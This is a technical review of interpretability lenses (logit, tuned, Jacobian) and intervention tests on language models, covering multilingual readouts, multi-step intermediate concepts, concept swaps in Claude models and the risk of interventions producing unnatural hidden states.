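Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that English plays a stronger role. They let four models write sentences freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, 720 sentences per model, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens readouts. For Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which had the least varied training data of the four. English equivalents were common for nouns and verbs but, in Aya and Llama 3.1 70B, rare for function words such as determiners.

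Some of these matches are ambiguous because words such as "water" are the same in Dutch and English, and Schut and colleagues mark them separately. The shares would also be easier to interpret if they were compared with those for a third language, such as how often German equivalents appear while a model writes French. If German equivalents appeared almost as often as English ones, the readouts would suggest shared concepts more than English.

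Their second experiment uses steering vectors instead of readouts. A steering vector is a direction added to a hidden state to push the output towards a topic. For example, subtracting the state the model computes for "hate" from the one for "love" gives a steering vector for "love". Schut and colleagues made steering vectors for various topics in several languages and counted how often each vector brought the target word into a coherent sentence. When the output was in another language, vectors made from English text still worked best, even better than vectors made from text in the output language. They take this as evidence against a representation that treats all languages alike.

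This is causal evidence that directions derived from English text affect output in other languages. It fits a model that selects words in English, but it also fits Wendler and colleagues' concept space, because Llama and similar models were trained on far more English than other languages, so English examples may give a cleaner estimate of a shared concept direction. Schut and colleagues also report that steering vectors for the same concept were fairly similar across languages, and that blending the states for one fact in two languages usually left the answer correct.

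*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) tests for shared concepts with activation patching. In one experiment, the researchers took a state from a prompt that translates a German word into Italian and inserted it into a prompt that translates a different French word into Chinese. They then measured the probabilities of both concepts in several languages, over 200 pairs of prompts. Because the two prompts differ in both concept and language, this design can distinguish one from the other. The researchers interpret the results as evidence for concept representations that don't belong to any language.

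### Different fitting texts, different languages

All the readouts by Wendler and colleagues and by Schut and colleagues come from the logit lens. With a fitted lens, the text used for fitting can also influence the language of the readout. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses on English text and on Chinese text and applied both to the same hidden states. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the lens fitted on English gave "London" and the lens fitted on Chinese gave 伦敦, the Chinese name for London.

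One comparison of lenses fitted on text in different languages used 80 prompts at four layers of each of two models. In Ministral-3-8B, the lenses for the two languages had different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. In a control, lenses fitted on separate samples of text in the same language differed on only 1% to 10% of prompts, so random variation between samples can't explain the disagreement between languages.

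In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts, and the English and German lenses on up to 87%. English and Chinese versions of a linear translator related to the tuned lens disagreed on up to 94% of prompts, so the effect isn't specific to the Jacobian lens.

He and colleagues also checked whether the apparent language changed by looking at the most common script across the layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the English lens gave mostly Latin script and the Chinese lens mostly Chinese characters. This split was less frequent when they fitted each lens on 300 texts instead of 100, although the top tokens disagreed about as often. The split did not occur on control prompts where both languages should give the same token, such as a digit.

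The flower example shows how this can happen. In English text, the later layers add nothing to the language coordinate, so a lens fitted on English learns a constant of (0, 0). In Chinese text they add (0, 3), so a lens fitted on Chinese learns that constant. From the same state (5, 0), the English lens gives "flower" a probability of 0.73, and the Chinese lens gives 花 0.88. A Jacobian lens has no constant, but its matrix is an average over the fitting texts, so it can also vary with their language.

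He and colleagues then looked for what the disagreeing readouts have in common. Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, splits each token's output vector $w_v$ into a few parts from a dictionary that all tokens share:

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\, d_i + r_v$$

Here $\mu$ is an average output vector, each $d_i$ is a direction called a readout feature, $z_{v,i}$ is that feature's weight for token $v$, and $r_v$ is the remainder. Most of the weights are zero. The token's logit is the dot product of this sum with the state that a lens passes to the output matrix, so it splits into one contribution from each feature, one from the average and one from the remainder. In the flower example, the concept is the largest contributor to both logits. It contributes all 5 points for "flower" and 4 of the 7 points for 花, where the language contributes the other 3.

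In real models too, the English and Chinese lenses often have different top tokens even though the same feature contributes most to both. At layer 26 of Qwen, the top tokens differed on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most on 75%. When He and colleagues counted only cases where the top tokens differed, across all four layers, the same feature still contributed most in 44% of cases in Qwen and 60% to 61% in Ministral. An earlier summary of *Sparse Readout Prism* reported a higher figure, with the same feature contributing most on 77 of 80 prompts. The layer-by-layer results in the revised paper are lower, and at the earliest layer tested, the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses shared a top feature on only 26% to 45% of prompts.

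Using features also doesn't remove the influence of the text a lens was fitted on. He and colleagues compared the full lists of feature contributions using cosine similarity. In Ministral, the similarity was 0.98 to 0.99 for two lenses fitted on the same language and about 0.70 for an English and a Chinese lens. For different concepts of the same type, it was below 0.10. The English and Chinese lenses therefore produce substantially similar lists for the same concept, but the fitting language still affects how much each feature contributes.

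The dictionary's features are independent of the texts used to fit the lenses, but not of all text. Although the earlier summary states that the method uses no text, the revised paper describes a training term computed on English passages. The features also depend on the dictionary's size and random starting point, so two dictionaries can reproduce the same score but divide it differently among features.

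In the debate about English, these results mainly affect conclusions drawn from fitted lenses. For instance, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a Jacobian lens to read English tokens from middle states on a Chinese prompt, and He and colleagues cite its inference that the computation happens in English. The logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so fitting text can't be the source of the English words that Wendler and colleagues found. Those words do depend on an output matrix that Llama 2 learned mostly from English. The steering and patching experiments avoid this problem because they change the model's states and measure its output.

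## Tests on prompts whose intermediate steps are known

Researchers can check whether a lens's readout is right by writing prompts that require a particular intermediate step. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer, 8. A model that works out the answer in steps has to identify the spider first. If a lens ranks "spider" highly at a middle layer, the word can't be left over from the prompt, and it isn't a forecast of the next token.

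These tests assume that the model takes the intermediate step. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda considers how this could fail for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The state might contain one direction for Frenchness in general and another for capital cities that add up to "Paris". A lens could then show "France" even though the model never identified the country as a separate step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely, mainly because, at the relevant layers, replacing the intermediate inside the model changed its answer more than replacing the answer did.

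### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and compared it with the two older lenses on prompts of this kind. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each entry of one vector on each entry of another. Here the first vector is the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$, and the second is the final hidden state at position $t'$. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

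$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, all positions $t$ in them, and for each $t$ the same position and all later ones. The lens multiplies the state by this matrix and then applies the model's usual output step:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l J_l^{\top})\, W_U$$

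If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes $\text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U$, which is the logit lens. The logit lens is therefore correct, to a first approximation, wherever the later layers on average pass small changes in the state through unaltered.

The two cat and dog models show what the matrix corrects for. In the model that swaps its coordinates on every prompt, a small change in the first coordinate becomes the same change in the second, so the Jacobian is the swap matrix and the lens correctly turns (0, 2) into (2, 0). In the other model, a later layer adds (2, −2) because of an earlier word, whatever the current state is. Adding a fixed vector doesn't affect the derivative, so the matrix is the identity and the lens shows "dog", which the state favours at that point.

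Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects how that prompt happens to use a concept. The average keeps the words that a direction generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, so the readout is a list of those words rather than an estimate of the next one. But a single average may blur contexts in which the later layers behave differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* addresses this with a variant that sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights.

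Including later positions matters a great deal. Nanda explains that in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at the word "Jordan", although neither is likely to be the next token. A Jacobian that covers later outputs can pick up these facts. He also points out that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the lens limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured advantage therefore seems to come from including later tokens, although Gurnee and colleagues emphasise the correction of coordinates. The tests may understate the benefit of that correction, however, because an intermediate step gets full credit even if it appears only in late layers, where the logit lens already works well.

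*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The logit lens showed continuations such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers, and "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to 24. This is only one prompt, but readers can try others on Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* page, which offers the readouts for open models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

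### Six sets of prompts

For a systematic comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, which they call multihop (questions that take several steps), association, multilingual, order of operations, poetry and typo. For each prompt, they decided in advance which intermediate concept to look for and at which token position. Each concept was a single-token word that was neither in the prompt nor the model's prediction.

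Their measure, pass@k, is the share of intermediates that a lens places among its top $k$ tokens in at least one layer. To get one number per lens, they plotted pass@k against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. Suppose a lens recovers 40% of the intermediates at $k = 1$, 60% at $k = 10$ and 80% at $k = 100$. The average is 0.5 over the first interval and 0.7 over the second, so its score is 0.6.

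The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on the multihop and association prompts and a substantial lead on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on association and poetry, where the next token at the chosen position is a period or a line break. The tuned lens forecasts the next token, so it is unlikely to show anything else there.

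Accepting a match at any layer makes the test easier to pass. The paper generally reports results for 25 layers, so at $k = 10$ a lens could show up to 250 different tokens per prompt. Luck still can't explain the scores, because 250 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would include the right one only 0.25% of the time. But the rule favours lenses whose readouts change from layer to layer over those that repeat the same tokens. The score also ignores false positives, which are concepts that rank highly even though the model isn't computing them. Gurnee and colleagues say that some of the Jacobian lens's top tokens made no sense to them, and that they have not measured systematically how often this happens.

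### The tuned lens skips to the answer

The paper also compares the three lenses on six example prompts. It gives depth on a scale from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network. In one multihop question, the intermediate step is Mars and the answer is "red". The Jacobian lens produced "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens produced "red" from layer 38 onward.

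The other examples followed the same pattern. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently, the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", while the logit lens showed only the two numbers. On the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the Jacobian lens gave a coherent series of concepts, the logit lens gave mostly noise, and the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence. Intermediates such as "Mars" and "nine" did appear in some tuned lens readouts, but they ranked below the predicted output. Gurnee and colleagues picked these six prompts to illustrate the weaknesses of the older lenses, so the results don't show how often those weaknesses occur.

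They suggest that the tuned lens picks up early signals of what kind of token the answer will be and then shows the likeliest token of that kind. The state at layer 38 may instead already contain specific evidence for "red". A question that leads to a planet of another color could help distinguish these explanations. If the tuned lens showed "red" at layer 38 there too, "red" would be its default for color questions. If it showed the correct color, the state would have to contain evidence for that answer.

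A calculation with several steps is a stricter test because the order of the intermediate results is also known. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. None of these numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens's readouts in the first third of the network. They then rose in the rankings together until they separated around layer 71. The number 21 reached first place, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. A lens that responded to numbers just because they were related to the problem would be unlikely to produce this order.

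### Why the ranking reverses on next-token prediction

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how closely each lens matches the model's own next-token distribution, and the order of the lenses reversed. The tuned lens matched it best at every depth. The Jacobian lens matched it worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network.

A small model without normalisation shows how one readout can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Its states have three coordinates $(m, q, r)$. At a middle layer, $m$ is 5 if the text points to Mars and 0 otherwise, $q$ is 1 if the text asks for a color and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is 0. The logit of "Mars" is $m$ and the logit of "red" is $r$. A later layer adds $2mq$ to $r$, so when the text asks for the color of Mars, the state goes from (5, 1, 0) to (5, 1, 10). If only these two tokens are counted, "red" then has a probability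 of 0.99.

A translator can't multiply $m$ by $q$, but it can set the logit of "red" to $2m + 10q - 10$. This equals the model's logit on the Mars question and when only one of the two conditions holds. It is too low only when the text involves neither Mars nor colors, where "red" is an unlikely next word anyway. The tuned lens can therefore show "red" at the middle layer, before the model has computed it.

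The Jacobian lens depends on the derivative of $2mq$, which is $2q$ with respect to $m$ and $2m$ with respect to $q$. Suppose 5% of positions call for a color and 1% point to Mars. Both derivatives then average 0.1. From the state (5, 1, 0), the lens computes a logit of 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6 for "red" and leaves "Mars" at 5. It shows the intermediate because the step from Mars to red happens in too few contexts to have much effect on the average. This readout predicts the output very poorly, with a KL divergence of about 6.3 bits.

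The logit lens would also show "Mars" here, because this model uses the same coordinates in every layer. In real models the coordinates change between layers, which is consistent with the logit lens coming second at recovering intermediates. The Jacobian lens predicts the next token even less well than the logit lens, which this example doesn't explain. One likely reason is that the Jacobian lens's matrix mixes the effect on the next token with effects on all later tokens.

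Nanda makes the same distinction. A method that fits the end result from the current state also picks up whatever the later layers usually compute from that state. The Jacobian describes what an infinitesimal increase in a concept would add to the output, and such a small change doesn't set off the further processing that a strongly active concept would.

The reversal also helps interpret *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner. The post measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. One would expect this from Anthropic's results, and the logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The post didn't use prompts with known intermediate steps, so it doesn't contradict the main claim.

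In the post, the Jacobian lens also gave much lower probabilities to the tokens one to five positions ahead, which is harder to explain because its matrix includes effects on later positions. But most tokens in ordinary text are predictable connecting words, so this test still mainly measures forecasting.

The post also shows that such scores can be misleading. When its author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the matrix, the Jacobian lens scored higher than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas, which score well because they are common.

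### Where the three lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another on ordinary text. They measured how often two lenses had the same top token, how much their distributions differed, and how similar their directions for each vocabulary token were.

| Depth | Jacobian and logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | almost never share a top token; directions nearly perpendicular | almost never shares a top token with either |
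| about 38–58 | directions grow similar, but top tokens still rarely match | readouts still differ from both |
| about 62–92 | readouts converge | remains the outlier |
| final few layers | nearly identical | nearly identical to both |

In the second range, the average cosine similarity between the Jacobian and logit lens directions rises from near zero to about 0.7, yet the readouts hardly agree. A cosine of 0.7 means that only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. With so many tokens to rank, the other half is enough to change which one comes first. These are also the layers where the Jacobian lens most often shows intermediate steps that the logit lens misses.

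All three lenses converge on the model's actual output in the final layers, so their agreement there is little evidence of which lens is right. Claims about intermediate steps depend on the middle layers, where the choice of lens matters most.

### Images as known answers

Images provide another test with known answers, because a judge can check whether a word fits the picture. In most of the experiments in *LatentLens*, the researchers trained only the small network that converts an image encoder's output into visual tokens for a language model, and left the language model unchanged.

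The LatentLens method describes visual tokens without using the output matrix. It runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores the hidden states of the caption tokens at eight layers. To describe a visual token, it finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to it and returns the words and captions they came from. For a patch showing part of a building, the closest match was the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

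GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the top five words fitted the patch, was related to it, or described something elsewhere in the image. Its judgements agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, LatentLens gave a fitting description for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Part of this gap may come from the captions, since even a poor match returns a word that someone used to describe a picture, whereas the logit lens chooses from the entire vocabulary, including word fragments.

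A tuned lens seems unlikely to narrow this gap much, because the next token at an image patch is probably about as uninformative as the line break in the poetry prompts. *LatentLens* also found that visual tokens in the first layers most resemble the states of caption words from middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16. Describing those early visual tokens usefully may therefore require comparing them with states from deeper in the network.

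### Concepts without a token of their own

The six prompt sets include only single-token intermediates, which suits all three lenses. For a question whose intermediate was "photosynthesis", the Jacobian lens could show at best the fragment "phot". Longer names require a workaround. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, looks for the first token of each important word in a name and discards tokens that could stand for more than one candidate.

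On 126 further multihop prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens succeeded much less often on longer intermediates. They therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would naturally come next. They averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for how the state's dimensions vary together. These directions worked about equally well for words of any length.

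The template lens, however, sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, just as the tuned lens does. Both methods are fitted to predict what the model outputs next. Since the two lenses are built so differently, their shared fault suggests that the cause is this goal rather than a detail of how the tuned lens is trained.

A model can also use an intermediate result that the readout doesn't show. To continue a text with lines of even width, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line. Claude broke the lines at about the right place, but the Jacobian lens showed no numbers at any position in the prompt. When the question asked for the length of the line instead, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage. If a concept is missing from the readout, that is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

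This also makes the noisy readouts in the first third of the network hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing a word could name or the average Jacobian is too crude that far from the output.

### Tests on other models

The team that developed the Jacobian lens ran the main comparison and chose its prompts, intermediate steps and positions. The team also used these prompts to compare versions of its lens, though the versions scored similarly.

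Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a matrix averaged over only 25 prompts. They had to write new questions that this weaker model could answer. The results on the multilingual and typo prompts replicated. Scores on the association prompts were low, but relevant words ranked far above others, and Nanda counts this as a success. The poetry and arithmetic results failed to replicate, which he says may be due to mistakes in the experiment or to the weaker model. The multihop results were weak, and he suspects the questions were too easy to require a separate intermediate step.

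Nanda also cautions that English tokens may have slightly longer output vectors than others, which would make their scores vary more and put them in the top $k$ more often. On the multilingual prompts, an English intermediate would then be easier to find for reasons unrelated to how the model reaches its answer.

Lenses recover less from smaller models. The online tutorial *The Jacobian lens* ran the comparison on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and neither lens recovered much. The Jacobian lens scored 0.039 on poetry and 0.053 on association, against 0.031 and 0.003 for the logit lens.

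The method may also need changes for other architectures. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies two models that pass the state through the same layers several times. The lens gave usable readouts on neither model when the target was the final state, as in the original method. Computing the Jacobian to other points in the computation gave usable readouts, with the rest of the fitting procedure unchanged.

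## Interventions: does the model use what the lens reads?

A lens can rank "spider" first at a middle layer even if later layers use a different direction to work out the number of legs. To check, researchers change the hidden state along directions that affect the lens's readout, run the remaining layers and measure the effect on the output. In the two-bit model, flipping $b$ reversed the tuned lens's readout but left the output unchanged. Researchers intervene on real models to look for the same kind of mismatch.

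### The directions that matter to the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues developed a method called causal basis extraction, which starts with the lens alone. Let $v$ be a direction in the hidden state, written as a vector of length one, and let $m_v$ be the average of $h \cdot v$ over a sample of text. Mean ablation sets a state to this average along $v$ and leaves all perpendicular directions alone:

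$$r(h, v) = h - (h \cdot v - m_v)\, v$$

The influence of $v$ on the lens is the average KL divergence between the readouts before and after the ablation:

$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\text{TunedLens}(h) \parallel \text{TunedLens}(r(h,v))\big)\big]$$

An optimiser uses 131,072 tokens of text to search for the direction with the greatest influence. It then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to all those already found, until the directions span the whole state. Hidden states in Pythia 410M have 1,024 entries, so a full set takes 1,024 searches per layer. The optimiser sometimes finds a more influential direction after a less influential one, so the researchers sort the list at the end.

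Next, they run the model up to the same layer, ablate one of these directions at every token position, and run the remaining layers. The KL divergence between the original output and the new one is the direction's influence on the model, which gives each direction one score for the lens and one for the model.

In the two-bit model, $b$ averages zero, so ablating its direction turns every state at layer $l$ into (0, 0). The lens's prediction changes from 90–10 to 50–50, so the ablation has an influence of 0.53 bits on the lens but none on the model. If a real tuned lens relied on many features like $b$, a plot of the two influences would show many directions with a high influence on the lens and a low influence on the model.

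At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues found no directions that strongly affected the lens's readout but barely affected the model's output. Across directions, the effects of ablation on the lens and on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since ablating even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits, including some that barely affected the readout. One likely reason is that the lens reads a single position, while ablating a direction at every position also changes what later attention heads copy between positions.

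The correlation may partly reflect how much the states vary along each direction. Ablating a high-variance direction changes the state more, which tends to raise both scores. A comparison with random directions of equal variance would show how much of the 0.89 correlation this explains. The absence of directions like $b$ is stronger evidence, because high variance alone would not make the model respond to a feature that its later layers do not use.

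### Whether the lens and the model move the same way

An ablation could affect the lens and the model equally strongly but in different ways, for instance by making "Rome" more likely in one and "Paris" more likely in the other. Belrose and colleagues therefore also measured stimulus-response alignment. They replaced a state's values along the layer's ten most influential directions with values from another randomly chosen text, one token position at a time. The change in the lens readout is the stimulus, and the change in the model's output is the response.

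To compare the two, they computed how much the log-probability of each token changed and subtracted the average change. They weighted each token by its probability in the model's original output, so unlikely tokens have little effect. The alignment is the cosine similarity between the two lists of changes.

Suppose only "Rome", "Paris" and "London" count, with equal weight. After subtracting the average, the changes are +2, −1 and −1 in the lens and +1, −1 and 0 in the model. The alignment is then

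$$\frac{2 \cdot 1 + (-1)(-1) + (-1) \cdot 0}{\sqrt{6}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.87$$

Alignment measures only the direction of the model's changes, so it would be the same if they were all ten times larger. This makes it a useful complement to causal basis extraction, which measures only their size.

In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, as one would expect, since fewer layers separate the readout from the output. It was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. But the researchers tested each lens on its own ten directions, so the comparison does not show how the two lenses would respond to the same change.

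### Removing and exchanging a named concept

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests directions for particular words. Apart from normalisation, every lens scores a token by the dot product of the hidden state and a vector for that token. The logit lens uses the token's column of $W_U$, and the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens each transform that column with their own matrix. The three lenses therefore give three candidate directions for "spider".

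For each lens, the researchers removed the state's component along that lens's direction for the intermediate step and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's output changed. On the multihop questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

This result alone is weaker evidence than it seems. The Jacobian lens's matrix comes from the effects of hidden states on outputs, so its directions should have large effects of some kind. A large change in the output doesn't show that the direction represents the concept.

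Exchanging one concept for another is a stricter test, because it predicts a specific new answer. To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers find the coefficients $c_s$ and $c_a$ for which $c_s v_s + c_a v_a$ comes closest to the hidden state, where $v_s$ and $v_a$ are the lens vectors for the two words. They then exchange the coefficients:

$$h' = h + (c_a - c_s)(v_s - v_a)$$

After the swap, a state that contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. Making this swap at every token position of the prompt about the animal that spins webs changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

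A repeat of the test used 50 two-step questions, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category. Swaps with the Jacobian lens changed the answer to the one the replacement implied in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps with the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

A swap could also succeed if the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6". The researchers therefore also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

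The earlier arithmetic example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, rules out this explanation more directly. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing the intermediate value 42 with 63 made 70 the top prediction, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Both swaps inserted 63, so a fixed association between that number and an answer can't explain the two different answers. Later layers must have used 63 in place of the original value and applied the remaining steps to it.

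Swaps don't work for every kind of concept. Gurnee and colleagues tried the same swap on prompts that ask different questions about one thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when they doubled the size of the change. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, but no number swaps did. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was weak in the lens. The model may represent those concepts along directions that the lens doesn't find.

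### A small part of the state with a large effect

The hidden state contains far more than a few word directions. To measure how much of a concept's effect these directions carry, Gurnee and colleagues first built a representation of the concept without using a lens. They asked the model to tell them about the concept, recorded the hidden state just before the response, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector with a weighted sum of 16 Jacobian lens vectors, which accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance.

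The researchers next asked the model to think of something from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They swapped the model's choice for another item in either a small part of the concept vectors or the remainder. Swapping the small part brought the new item into the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping the lens vectors of the two words directly succeeded in 88% of trials.

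The researchers rescaled all these changes to the same size. Because one part holds 6.5% of the variance and the remainder holds 93.5%, rescaling enlarges the small part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that the model's report is much more sensitive to a change along the lens directions than to an equally large change in the remainder, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size.

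Even the remainder's small effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer. They conclude that the remainder acts through the lens directions. But near the output, a word's lens coordinate almost determines its score, so holding it fixed would keep the word from getting the highest score however the remainder acts.

A version with two-step questions avoids this problem because it holds the intermediate concept fixed rather than the answer. For 90 questions, the researchers built a vector for the intermediate concept from other prompts that implied it in different ways. The part of the vector made of lens directions accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's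 lens coordinates fixed. The remainder thus has a considerable effect, but most of it seems to depend on later layers writing the concept back into the lens directions.

### Why the tuned lens passes one test and does worse on the other

Causal basis extraction found that directions important to the tuned lens are also important to the model, while the experiments on Claude found that the tuned lens's directions have comparatively little effect on answers to multi-step questions. These results are compatible because Belrose and colleagues started with the directions the lens relies on and checked whether the model uses all of them, whereas Gurnee and colleagues started with a concept the model needs and checked how well each lens's direction for that word captures it.

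A tuned lens can pass the first test and do badly on the second. Its direction for "Mars" combines every cue that "Mars" will be the next token. All these cues may affect the model's output somehow, so none would stand out as unused. But if only some of them matter for working out the planet's color, removing the combined direction removes little of what that step needs.

Averaging also makes the first test insensitive to rare computations. Suppose a direction matters only at one position in 1,000, where ablating it changes the output by 3 bits. Its average influence is 0.003 bits, hardly more than the 0.002 bits of the least influential directions in Pythia 410M. A lens could miss this direction and the correlation would barely change. On prompts chosen because the direction matters there, the same ablation would change the output by 3 bits on average.

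In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active Jacobian lens directions at each position, over a range of layers in Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was likely to output next. The most extensive version of this ablation reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero. The ablation had much less effect on next-token predictions at most positions in ordinary text, and scores for classifying sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions stayed close to normal.

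The two teams also studied very different models, a Pythia with 410 million parameters and Anthropic's commercial Claude models. Running both tests on one model would show how much of the difference in results comes from the tests.

### The same readout can matter for one task and not another

Whether a model uses a concept can depend on the question. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages that never named the language they were written in. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens whether Claude was asked to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the language changed partway through. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question.

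The model now named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were similar across eight passages. Continuing the text in Spanish requires information about the language, so the model must get it from another source, such as the words of the passage or other parts of the hidden states.

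The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. In another experiment, 63 prompts each hinted at a concept, such as France through croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it in earlier layers had little effect when the task was to name the country, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different one. Testing only the first task would have suggested that the model doesn't use this direction in the earlier layers.

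### When an intervention creates an unnatural state

Interventions produce hidden states that the model did not compute itself, and later layers may process these states in ways they never process natural ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a disc. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre.

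The same can happen with the resampling in the alignment experiment. Belrose and colleagues chose it because the inserted values come from real text, which should keep the states fairly natural. But combining ten values from one text with the rest of the state from another may still produce a state that no text would.

Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore what is unnatural about it. Grant and colleagues are more concerned about changes that activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. The intervention can then produce the predicted answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. For example, a double-strength swap might push "China" beyond any value it has on real text and activate such a pathway.

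Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The planted units are silent on every prompt in their benchmark but can fire after an intervention. Switching them off shows whether a successful intervention depended on them. One method they tested, distributed alignment search, learns a direction such that swapping two states' components along it changes the output as predicted. When they trained this search on models with planted pathways, using a task about gendered pronouns, 81–100% of its successes came mainly from those pathways. These figures exclude the hardest variant, in which every neuron stays within its natural range.

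On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far an altered state is from natural ones did worse than chance at catching these cases, because the states that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the others were. Liu and Chen propose holding later neurons within the range they have on natural inputs with the same output and measuring how much of the effect disappears. This worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unnatural.

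Their results on unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when the researchers barred the search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

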